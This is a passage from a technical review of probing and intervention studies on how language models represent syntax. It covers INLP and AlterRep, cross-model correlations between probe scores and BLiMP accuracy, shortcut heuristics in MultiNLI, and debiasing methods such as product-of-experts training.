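Amnesic probing would imply that this model uses neither of the features that determine the answer, and hardly uses the answer itself. A similar model lost 16.5 points when INLP erased the label, but lost nothing when INLP erased either feature alone.

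The last row shows that INLP failed to erase the label, because the classifier head still labeled 78% of the altered vectors correctly. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP removed too few directions from highly redundant vectors. Another possibility is that RoBERTa's standard classifier head, which has a hidden layer, picked up nonlinear information that the linear probes missed.

This casts doubt on the finding that BERT's output layer does not use phrase boundaries, since that finding also came from removing a few directions for a property with two labels. But removing a few directions can affect predictions. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used mean projection to remove only 12 directions for coarse parts of speech, BERT's word accuracy fell from 94% to 87%.

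Rozanova and colleagues propose the opposite operation, *mnestic probing*, which keeps only the directions that the probes found. Accuracy rose quickly as they kept more directions for the label or for the two features combined, and almost as quickly for the relation between the terms. For monotonicity, it rose only slightly faster than with random directions. The test shows that certain directions are enough for the head to answer correctly, but not that the head depends on them when the rest of the vector is intact. The test also requires comparisons with many random sets of directions, because as few as three random directions sometimes did as well as the full vector.

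### Shared components in newer models

More recent studies look for the parts of a model that handle a grammatical rule, instead of directions that a probe has learned. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, using a benchmark of 67 grammatical phenomena, each with 1,000 pairs of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

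For each phenomenon, they took half of the pairs and found the 1% of units (single numbers in the model's vectors) whose size differed most between the two kinds of sentence. They then set those units to zero and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 when they zeroed randomly chosen units. The average loss ranged from 20.91 points in a Gemma model to 0.76 in a DeepSeek model, so the evidence is strong for some models and close to absent for others.

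Agreement between subject and verb, between determiner and noun, and between a pronoun such as "herself" and its antecedent relied partly on the same units. These three kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units with one another, but only 6% to 8% with other phenomena. However, the selection compares correct sentences with faulty ones, so some of these units may react to an error without representing the structure that makes the sentence wrong.

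*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) uses activation patching, which needs no probe. The method runs a model on two almost identical sentences, copies one component's output from the first run into the second, and measures how far the second run's prediction moves toward the first's. For example, "The man knows who the teacher liked" can end there, because "who" is the object of "liked", while "The man knows that the teacher liked" needs another word, such as "her".

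They tested models from the Pythia and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on seven constructions with this kind of dependency. In the smallest Pythia model, the same few attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, mattered across the constructions. The three most notable heads were in the eighth and tenth layers. Strengthening the components they had identified also improved the models' judgments of which sentences are acceptable.

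Words such as "any" and "ever" usually need a negation, a question or something similar earlier in the sentence. For these words, however, the components that mattered varied among the eight constructions tested. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that these words depend on meaning as well as syntax. A model can therefore have a shared mechanism for one grammatical pattern and several separate ones for another.

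The shared mechanism took longer to develop for rare constructions. In one English corpus, embedded questions such as the "who" example are about 15 times as frequent as sentences like "Who the boss likes is you". In Pythia's word vectors, the patching effect for embedded questions was close to its final strength after 4,000 training steps, while the effect for the rarer type was still below its final strength after 10,000.

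### Collateral damage and unnatural vectors

The main objection to all these experiments is that an intervention may change more than its target, or produce vectors that the model would never compute from real text. A change in the output would then be weak evidence of how the model normally works.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well several methods avoid the first problem. They altered what BERT encodes about the number of the subject in sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door". Separate probes, trained on other data, then checked the altered vectors. *Completeness* is how fully the subject's number changed. *Selectivity*, which here has a different meaning from Hewitt and Liang's, is how well the number of the other noun survived. Both run from 0 to 1, and reliability is their harmonic mean, 2CS / (C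 + S). The scores below are for the last layer:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (reverses directions) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (follows a probe's gradient) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP (deletes directions) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

AlterRep and INLP used the same probes, so their results differ because AlterRep reverses directions while INLP deletes them. Canby and colleagues' explanation is that no natural sentence corresponds to a deletion. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a real sentence with a plural subject, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. In the two-dimensional example, deletion moves "doctor" to (−4, 3), halfway between the noun and the verb, where there is no word.

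The checking probes were not trained on such in-between vectors, so their errors may partly explain INLP's low completeness. In layers 1 to 9, methods that follow a nonlinear probe's gradient were more reliable than AlterRep.

Changing a property to another real value can also produce unnatural vectors. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this with a simple proof. If the natural vectors fill a disc of radius r around the origin, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the center and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also tested three common intervention methods on real models, and all three moved the vectors away from their natural distribution.

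AlterRep could have this problem too, because Ravfogel and colleagues multiplied the component along each direction by four. Doing so in the example would move "doctor" to (−16, −13), far beyond "dances" at (−7, −1).

An unnatural vector can be harmless. For example, if the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, any change v with Wv = 0 has no effect on the result. A change is harmful when it activates a pathway that the model does not use on real text. That pathway could even produce the output that a false hypothesis predicts, making the hypothesis seem correct. To reduce this risk, Grant and colleagues added a training objective that keeps altered vectors close to natural ones. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the objective reduced the divergence between altered and natural vectors without making the intervention less accurate, though they present it as a first step.

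Another safeguard is to predict where an intervention should have no effect. Ravfogel and colleagues expected the clause boundary to matter only when the two nouns differ in number. They found no significant change when the nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause, and random directions did not reproduce the pattern. General damage would be unlikely to change predictions only in the expected cases. The results were similar with multipliers other than four.

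## Probe scores and grammatical behaviour across 32 language models

Intervention experiments test one model at a time, but Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared 32 in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*. They found almost no relationship between how accurately probes recovered syntax trees from a model and how well that model did on tests of grammar. If the trees reflected models' grammatical knowledge, models with more accurate trees should also have done better on the tests.

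### Minimal pairs

The grammar test was BLiMP, the benchmark of 67 datasets that Kryvosheieva and colleagues also used. It consists of minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in a single grammatical point (*BLiMP*, 2019). In one pair, the correct sentence is "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the faulty one ends in "donates". The subject, "guests", is plural, but the noun next to the verb, "waiter", is singular, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would prefer the faulty sentence.

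Agarwal and colleagues added up the log probabilities of the tokens in each sentence to see whether a left-to-right model gave the correct sentence the higher probability. Masked models such as RoBERTa don't assign a probability to a whole sentence, so they hid one token at a time and added up the log probabilities of the hidden tokens.

They grouped the datasets into 13 phenomena. Besides subject-verb agreement, these include anaphor agreement ("The doctors blamed themselves", not "herself") and filler-gap dependencies, such as the link between "who" and "liked" in "The man knows who the teacher liked".

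Like HANS, BLiMP is generated from templates. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) argues that sentences made this way often have little structural variety and implausible meanings. In one BLiMP example, guests conceal waiters.

### Three syntactic probes and a control

Agarwal and colleagues trained three linear probes on the Penn Treebank and used the probes' accuracy there to pick a layer for each model. They then ran the probes on BLiMP's correct sentences. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they first subtracted each word's starting vector from its vector in the chosen layer.

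The structural probe had a 256-dimensional output. The orthogonal structural probe predicts the same tree distances, but replaces the matrix B with a rotation followed by a separate stretching factor for each dimension. Its inventors reported that it was about as accurate and less prone to memorizing the training trees. Both are scored by UUAS. The head word probe picks each word's head from among the other words and a root symbol. Its score is the unlabeled attachment score (UAS), the share of words whose head it picks correctly, so a link counts only if its direction is right.

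A model with generally better vectors might do well on both the probes and BLiMP for reasons unrelated to syntax. To check for this, Agarwal and colleagues trained a control probe to predict the distance between two words' GloVe vectors, which do not change with the sentence. The control probe uses only pairs of words with the same part-of-speech tag, such as "conceal" and "donate" in the example, so that it cannot score well just by telling nouns from verbs. Its score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual distances.

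They also ran 500 words through the models, each in ten different sentences. The control probe's output for each word hardly changed between sentences, so the probe had discarded nearly everything that depends on context, including the word's place in the tree.

### The regression across models

For each probe, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a line through 32 points, one per model:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

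They ran the control probe twice, on the layers chosen for the structural probe and on those chosen for the head word probe:

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, head word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

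With a slope of 0.133, a model whose UUAS is ten points higher would be expected to score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. If there were no relationship, a slope at least this far from zero would occur about 12% of the time. The structural probe's score accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models (adjusted R²). The only significant result in the table is for a control probe, which accounts for 12% of the variation.

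Agarwal and colleagues then ran a separate regression for each phenomenon and corrected the p-values for the 13 tests. The structural probe's score predicted accuracy only on anaphor agreement (slope 0.165, p = 0.019, adjusted R² 0.268). The orthogonal probe's score also predicted accuracy only on anaphor agreement, and the head word probe's score did not predict accuracy on any phenomenon. On subject-verb agreement, where a syntax tree should help most, the structural probe's slope was slightly negative and not significant.

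The researchers distrust the anaphor result because the control probe produced a similar one. Its score predicted accuracy on irregular forms, such as "broke" and "broken", with a slope of 0.287 and an adjusted R² of 0.299, so a probe without syntax can still predict accuracy on a grammatical task. But this argument is indirect, since the control probe did not predict accuracy on anaphor agreement itself, and adding its score to the regression barely changed the structural probe's slope. Also, knowing that "broken" is not a past tense largely depends on knowing the word, which is close to what the control probe measures.

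The narrow range of scores is a better reason for caution. Accuracy on anaphor agreement ran from about 93% to 100%, so a few weaker models could account for the whole slope, a possibility Agarwal and colleagues also raise.

The reported R² values imply that the structural probe would have passed an uncorrected significance test on five phenomena, but two of the five slopes are negative. On ellipsis, for example, models with more accurate trees did worse. That would be strange if the trees were responsible for the models' grammatical accuracy, and it suggests that other differences between the models produce at least some of these correlations.

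### Links that should decide the answer

UUAS counts every link in a sentence, and most of them are irrelevant to the choice between two verb forms. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked at single links in four difficult datasets. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the critical link joins "prints" to "aggravate". In the two filler-gap datasets, it joins the question word to the verb that takes that word as its object.

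Universal Dependencies does not always link the subject to the verb that agrees with it. In a phrase such as "have alarmed", it links the subject to "alarmed", but "have" agrees with the subject. Agarwal and colleagues dropped pairs with this mismatch, which left 236 of the 1,000 pairs in one agreement dataset and 345 in the other. The filler-gap datasets lost far fewer.

For each remaining pair, the researchers checked whether the structural probe found the critical link and whether the model preferred the correct sentence. In three of the four datasets, the probe and the model were either both right or both wrong on 40% to 60% of pairs for most models.

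We would expect rates like these if the outcomes were unrelated. If the probe finds the link in a share a of the pairs and the model is right in a share b, then two independent outcomes match in a share

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.7, this is 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54, or 54%. A higher match rate would not by itself show a connection either. In the dataset with the vase, the probe found the link in roughly 80% to 100% of sentences. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, independent outcomes would match 74% of the time.

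Agreement also requires more than a subject-verb link. The model must encode that "prints" is plural, which an undirected tree does not record, and use that information to select the verb form. A model could therefore represent the link perfectly and still produce the wrong form.

Finally, Agarwal and colleagues compared each model's UUAS on the pairs it got right with its UUAS on the pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 datasets had at least five models whose trees were significantly better for the pairs they got right. But many of these tests had little chance of finding a difference, because sentences from one template have similar trees and a model that rarely fails provides few wrong answers to compare.

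### What a missing correlation can show

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing does not reliably reveal a model's syntactic knowledge, and that tests like BLiMP should be the standard for measuring it. Their results show that a ranking of models by UUAS can't be expected to hold for grammatical behavior, but they are weaker evidence about whether the models rely on the structure that the probes find.

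With only 32 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.35 to be significant, and the structural probe's correlation is 0.28. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would fail to detect it about six times in ten. The data are compatible with any slope from about −0.04 to 0.30, which excludes a strong relationship but not a modest one. The models are also not independent, since they include four versions of GPT-2, four of Pythia, four of T5 and five of Llama.

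The models also performed at similar levels, with overall accuracies between about 78% and 86%. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a systematic review of 337 articles, reports an average of 72% in published BLiMP results, with higher scores for larger models and those trained on more data. A sample with more weak models might show a clearer correlation, but model size and training data could then explain it.

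Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that probes other than these three might also give a different result. A probe may read a copy of the information that the model doesn't use. Tucker and colleagues found this in a question-answering model before they introduced dropout probes.

Two studies from 2026 show that language models encode grammatical information that a tree score does not measure. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to tell ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The probe receives only the last token's vector. In six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, its scores separated BLiMP's grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones better than the models' own probabilities did. It was worse than those probabilities at telling plausible sentences from implausible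 ones, so it was not simply detecting plausibility.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models. They averaged the vectors of acceptable sentences from the linguistics literature, averaged those of unacceptable ones, and used the difference between the averages as the probe's direction. The probe beat a version with shuffled labels on 13% of BLiMP's datasets for the smallest model (14 million parameters) and on 94% for the largest (14 billion).

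Li and Kim also tested whether the probe merely detects probable sentences. They refitted it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should have failed under this test, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

Given these results, the missing correlation is poor evidence that the vectors contain little usable grammar. But the results don't show that models use the directions these probes found. In Wang and colleagues' models, the probe's scores on BLiMP sentences correlated only weakly with log probability (0.23 to 0.31). A weak correlation is expected even if the models use the information, because a sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are and how likely its content is.

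Most importantly, a correlation across models cannot show whether a given model uses the syntax it encodes. Suppose every model used its encoding of the subject to choose the verb, and all the encodings were good enough for most sentences. The remaining differences in accuracy would have other causes, and the correlation would be near zero, even though erasing the encoding would make every model less accurate. If larger models encoded syntax trees better and also handled grammar better, but for separate reasons, the two would correlate even if no model used the trees. The negative finding therefore does not preempt the question of whether models use what the probes find, although Agarwal and colleagues argue that it does. Only interventions of the kind described earlier can answer that question.

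The wider literature has a similar mismatch between probes and behavior. Graichen and colleagues classified the outcomes of 147 probing studies and found that 85% reported recovering syntax, with no substantial differences between phenomena. On BLiMP, by contrast, median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for several phenomena that also involve meaning, such as binding and quantifiers. Graichen and colleagues take this as support for Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion. Their count is coarse, though, because it records only whether each study reported success, and successful studies are more likely to be published.

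### Distance and depth in controlled sentences

One reason UUAS might not predict behavior is that it depends on sentence properties that affect the probe more than the model. Diego-Simón and colleagues (2025) tested this with 80,000 generated sentences that varied one property at a time. They applied the structural and polar probes to BERT-large, Llama 2 and Mistral.

To vary only the distance between subject and verb, the researchers put adverbs between them, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". The adverbs add no second noun that could be confused with the subject, and the subject still depends directly on the verb. Yet a distance of three words lowered the probes' accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's.

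The test sentences varied depth by nesting clauses inside one another, as in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves". The innermost subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are always adjacent, however deep they are in the tree. Accuracy on this pair fell as more clauses surrounded it. Within a single nested sentence, however, the probes did better on the inner pairs than on the outer ones because the inner words are closer together, so distance affected accuracy more than depth did.

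On the innermost pairs, distances between the models' raw vectors did as well as the trained probes. Linking neighbors correctly is so easy that it provides little evidence of whether the probe has found syntax.

Some faulty trees link the verb to both nouns in "The mouse by the cat moves". Agarwal and colleagues' test of single links would count even these trees as correct, because they contain the link from subject to verb. This may partly explain why the probe did so well on the dataset with the vase.

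The probes had more difficulty when the two nouns had the same number. Earlier studies that Diego-Simón and colleagues cite found the opposite for the models' own predictions, which favoured the correct verb form more confidently when the nouns matched. The same change to a sentence can thus make the probe's tree worse and the model's answer better. This may help explain the missing correlation, since it would weaken any link between UUAS and accuracy from sentence to sentence.

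Faulty verb forms also increased the probes' errors, as they do for human readers. A model could represent the subject abstractly and still be affected, because a verb that agrees with the wrong noun is evidence for a different structure. Adverbs provide no such evidence, so if two or three of them make a probe misidentify the subject, either the model represents the relation differently when the subject and verb are farther apart or the probe fails to detect it at that distance.

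Only some of the errors suggest that the probes rely on surface cues. Word predictability barely affected the probes, and they far outperformed the raw vectors in ordinary text, except on very deep links. This is evidence that they detect something more general than familiar word combinations, although nonsense-word experiments by Hall Maudslay and Cotterell suggest that word meaning still contributes to the scores.

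About half of the dependency links in English text join adjacent words, so a probe can reach a UUAS of 80% and still make many errors on the longer links that agreement tests are designed to examine. A stronger case for abstract syntax would need separate scores for each link length, with the grammatical relation held constant, and a comparison with raw vectors at each length.

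## Why a model adopts a heuristic, and what retraining changes

Training changes a model only in ways that reduce its loss on the training data. If a heuristic labels nearly all the relevant examples correctly, little loss remains from which the model could learn the valid rule.

### The loss that word overlap leaves

Fine-tuning minimizes cross-entropy, which charges the model −log₂ p bits for each pair, where p is the probability it gave the correct label. Of the 2,419 MultiNLI training pairs to which the overlap heuristic applies, 2,158 are entailments and 261 are not. The table shows what three rules would cost on them, treating neutral and contradiction as a single label:

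| Rule | Bits per entailed pair | Bits per other pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore overlap and give entailment 33.3%, its share of all pairs | 1.58 | 0.58 | 3,573 |
| Use overlap and give entailment 89.2%, its share of these pairs | 0.16 | 3.21 | 1,194 |
| Give the correct label 100% every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overlap heuristic removes two thirds of the loss. The valid rule could reduce the loss by at most another 1,194 bits, or 0.003 bits per pair across the whole training set. Raising the model's probability for every correct label from 80% to 80.2% would reduce it by as much.

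If a heuristic has no exceptions in the training data, a model that follows it has no loss left to reduce. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) built such a case from a first-letter task like Ravichander and colleagues', except that every entailed hypothesis in the training data also ends in *c*. A neural network learned to look only for the *c*, and scored 50% on a test set without that letter at the end.

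Both rules fit that training set perfectly, so the network's reliance on the *c* cannot be due to a difference in loss. The network probably relied on the *c* because it is easier to detect. Finding it requires checking only one string, while matching first letters requires comparing two.

### Predicting the choice from extractability

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested whether such differences in difficulty predict which feature a model will use. Each of their tasks has a target feature t, which always determines the label, and a spurious feature s, which usually occurs with it. In one task, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The target is agreement between subject and verb, and the spurious feature is a singular noun just before the verb:

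| Features present | Sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both | The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman. | grammatical |
| Only s | The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman. | ungrammatical |
| Neither | The piano teachers of the lawyers wounds the handyman. | ungrammatical |

The training data starts with equal numbers of the first and third kinds of sentence, on which t and s predict the label equally well. The researchers then add sentences of the second kind, on which s gives the wrong answer, until they make up between 0.1% and 50% of the data. In MultiNLI, the comparable share of examples that contradict the word-overlap heuristic is 0.07%.

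Extractability was measured with Voita and Titov's minimum description length (MDL), which is lower for features that are easier to extract. The ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t) is above 1 when the target feature t is easier to extract than the spurious feature s. If s takes 100 bits and t takes 400, the ratio is 0.25, so s is easier to extract.

This study updated the model's weights while measuring extractability, whereas most probing studies freeze them. The measure therefore describes how easily a model learns a feature during fine-tuning, which is closer to what the researchers wanted to predict than a probe's score on fixed vectors is.

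They first trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten numbers, where s was the presence of a 2. When the target was the presence of a 1 (ratio 1.26), the network made no errors once 0.1% of its training data counted against s. When the target was that the first and last numbers match (ratio 0.001), it kept making errors even when a large share of the data counted against s. The other two targets had ratios of 0.001 and 0.002, so this is thin evidence for a graded relationship.

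The main experiment used 20 pairs of features. The targets were agreement, the licensing of words such as "any", and filler-gap dependencies, and the spurious features included sentence length, tense and particular words. For each pair, Lovering and colleagues averaged a model's test score (F-score) over all the training mixtures. They then computed rank correlations between these averages and extractability:

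| Model | MDL(t) alone | MDL(s) alone | Ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.72 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.26 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 | −0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| T5 | −0.91 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| Recurrent network with GloVe vectors | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

The four pretrained models needed fewer counterexamples when the target feature was easier relative to the spurious one. When the target was easier than the spurious feature, the models tended to use it even if the training data gave them no reason to prefer it. When the target was much harder, they relied on the spurious feature even though they could learn the target on its own.

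For T5, the difficulty of the target alone predicted the scores better than the ratio did. The 20 pairs also come from only three grammatical phenomena, so they are not independent tests. Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown that extractability causes a model to rely on a feature. To test that, they suggest training a model on another task, such as parsing, to make syntax easier to extract, and then checking whether the model relies on syntax more.

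*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied the same measure to GPT-2 models that learned from rewards instead of labels, and found similar preferences. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier experiments on images, in which networks sometimes relied on a less predictive feature because it had a linear relationship to the label and the more predictive one did not.

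*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) combines the two factors, loss and difficulty, in one quantity. It treats a learner as looking for the shortest total description of the data, which consists of the rule plus whatever the rule fails to predict. Suppose the overlap heuristic takes 20 bits to describe and a syntactic rule takes 2,000:

| | Heuristic | Syntactic rule |
|---|---|---|
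| 2,419 overlapping pairs | 20 + 1,194 = 1,214 | 2,000 |
| Twice as many, with the same share of exceptions | 20 + 2,388 = 2,408 | 2,000 |

The heuristic wins on the smaller dataset and the syntactic rule on the larger one. If pretraining reduced the size of the syntactic rule to 1,000 bits, that rule would win on both. The rules' sizes in bits are invented, and researchers have no agreed way to measure them. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) points out that some researchers define a simple function by how many straight pieces its decision boundary needs, and others by how few parameters a model needs to learn it.

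### How pretraining shifts the preference

If pretraining makes syntax easier to use, models with more pretraining should choose syntactic rules more often. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning Which Features Matter* by pretraining RoBERTa models on 1 million to 1 billion words. They compared these with the public RoBERTa-base, whose pretraining data they estimate at 30 billion words.

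Each model was fine-tuned on 20 ambiguous tasks, each combining one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", while the negative ones have neither. Each test sentence has only one of the two features, so the model's answers show which rule it learned. The test sentences come from different templates, so recognizing a training template would not help.

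Before the ambiguous tasks, Warstadt and colleagues checked that the models could learn each feature when it was the only cue. Most models learned the features almost perfectly, even after little pretraining, though those pretrained on less than 100 million words learned two syntactic features poorly. On the ambiguous tasks, however, only RoBERTa-base often chose the linguistic rule.

The researchers then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones that fit only the linguistic rule:

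| Words of pretraining | Share of such sentences at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | not reached at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | wins in some tasks without any |

In one task that pitted irregular past-tense verbs against capitalization, RoBERTa-base needed only ten such sentences in 10,000. Among the surface features, most models relied heavily on capitalization but ignored sentence length.

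Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent linguistic features early and only much later learn that these features matter. But a feature that a model can learn almost perfectly may still be harder to extract than a surface cue. Further pretraining could keep making the feature easier to extract after accuracy has reached its ceiling, which would explain the later change in preference. Measuring description length at each stage of pretraining would test this. RoBERTa-base was also pretrained on news and web text that the smaller datasets lacked, so comparing it with the other models doesn't isolate the effect of data quantity.

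### Changing the data

Counterexamples increase the loss from relying on a heuristic. Adding the 405 sentence pairs with swapped subjects and objects from Min and colleagues' experiment to the 2,419 overlapping pairs raises the loss of the best overlap-only rule from 1,194 to 2,225 bits. That is still less than 0.006 bits per training pair, yet adding the swapped pairs was enough to eliminate BERT's errors on swaps.

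The kind of counterexample also mattered. Adding 1,215 swapped pairs raised accuracy on all non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS from 28% to 73%. Turning active sentences into passives helped much less, even on the non-entailed passives in HANS, where BERT scored 13% after training on the large set of swaps and 1% after training on the large set of passives. Combining the two kinds worked less well than using swaps alone.

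Min and colleagues suggest that passives contain obvious markers such as "by", so the model may learn to check word order only when it sees one. Swapped sentences have no such marker. In Lovering and colleagues' terms, the passive counterexamples contain a new spurious feature that is easy to extract.

The swaps also raised accuracy from 2% to 50% on pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", which look quite different from the swapped sentences. The other subsequence pairs improved much less.

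### Changing only the last layer

If fine-tuned encoders already separate the correct labels and only the head is misaligned, retraining the head should be enough. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tried this on several datasets, including MultiNLI. They fine-tuned BERT as usual, froze the encoder, and replaced the head with a new linear one trained on held-out pairs in which the heuristic no longer predicts the label.

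The heuristic here was that negation words such as "no" and "never" signal contradiction, so the results do not directly apply to word overlap. The new head's training data had equal numbers of pairs for each combination of label and presence or absence of negation. The main measure is accuracy on whichever of these groups the model handles worst:

| Method | Worst group | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
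| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.9% | 82.8% |
| New last layer | 74.7% | 82.1% |
| Group DRO | 77.7% | 81.4% |

Group DRO trains the whole model and gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. Replacing the last layer achieved three quarters of Group DRO's gain. Much of the problem with negation therefore lay in how that layer weighted the encoder's features.

This test is stricter than Delbari and Pilehvar's, in which the new boundary only had to classify HANS pairs. Here the new head has to label pairs with and without the cue, and its overall accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Accuracy on the worst group is still below the average, but its pairs may also be harder for other reasons.

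A new head can use only the information in the encoder's output. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained an image network on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a more complex image in the bottom half. Both halves always indicated the label during training. When the halves later conflicted, the network scored 0% on the worst group because it used only the digit.

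A new linear classifier trained on the network's features could still identify the bottom image accurately if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but was much less accurate on photos of cars and trucks. When 1% of the training pictures had a misleading digit, the classifier could identify the cars and trucks accurately too. A simple feature can thus keep a network from learning a much harder one, though a few counterexamples may prevent this.

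Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined last-layer retraining on medical data. They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, but that the retrained models remain susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Changing the loss

Product-of-experts training leaves the data as they are but reduces the reward for learning the heuristic. A bias model, which can use only the heuristic, gives each label a probability p_b. The main model gives it a probability p_m, and training minimizes the loss of their rescaled product:

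p_c = softmax(log p_b + log p_m)

Suppose the bias model sees high overlap and gives entailment 90% and the other two labels 5% each, while the main model starts with a third for each. The gradient on the main model's score for the correct label has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of that label:

| Correct label | Main model alone | With the bias model |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.67 | 0.10 |
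| Neutral | 0.67 | 0.95 |

The bias model already predicts the label of the entailed pair, so the main model learns little from it. Across MultiNLI's overlapping pairs, the 261 exceptions would now have a total gradient of 248, compared with 216 for the 2,158 entailments. After training, researchers use only the main model.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports a related experiment on SNLI with ELECTRA-small, a 14-million-parameter model. With product-of-experts training, accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, while agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. On 150 test pairs with negation and word overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six pairs.

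Despite its name, the method weights each example instead of multiplying probabilities. The weight falls as the hypothesis-only model becomes more confident, whether or not that model is right. An entailed hypothesis with the word "nobody" would therefore get a low weight, although a true product of experts would emphasize this kind of counterexample.

The agreement figures are also hard to interpret because Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 45.8% in one place and 57.7% in another. A perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model exactly when that model was right, so the ideal agreement equals its accuracy. If 45.8% is correct, the new training removed the excess agreement, but if 57.7% is correct, both models already agreed with the hypothesis-only model less often than a perfect model would.

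### Fairer predictions, more extractable bias

A model can rely less on overlap without encoding it less clearly. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained BERT with several debiasing methods, using five random seeds for each. Besides product of experts, they tested debiased focal loss, which multiplies the loss on each example by (1 − p_b)^γ, where p_b is the probability the bias model assigns to the correct label. With γ = 2, an example with p_b = 0.9 has its loss multiplied by 0.01.

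In some versions, the bias model received overlap features directly. In others, it was TinyBERT, a network so small that it tends to learn only simple patterns.

A linear probe then predicted from the classification token's vector whether all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. A second probe did the same for hypotheses that are subsequences of the premise. Mendelson and Belinkov report *compression*, the number of bits needed to send the labels without the vectors divided by the number needed with them. At a compression of 4, for example, 1,000 yes-or-no labels take 250 bits. Higher compression means that the bias is easier to extract:

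| Training on MultiNLI | Overlap: compression | Overlap: HANS, non-entailed | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3% | 4.2 | 17.4% |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT | 4.2 | 73.1% | 4.3 | 27.2% |
| Focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

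All eight debiased models outperformed ordinary BERT on these HANS pairs, and the bias was easier to extract from all eight. Strengthening the debiasing by raising γ also made the bias easier to extract. These results are compatible with those of Lovering and colleagues, who measured extractability before fine-tuning. Debiasing changes the reward for using a feature, so the feature's extractability afterwards may not reflect how much the model relies on it.

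There is weaker evidence that larger gains go with more extractable bias. Mendelson and Belinkov found a positive correlation across methods for six of seven combinations of dataset and bias, but each correlation is based on only six to eight models, and none would pass a standard significance test. On SNLI, two methods made overlap harder to extract than ordinary fine-tuning did and still improved accuracy on HANS.

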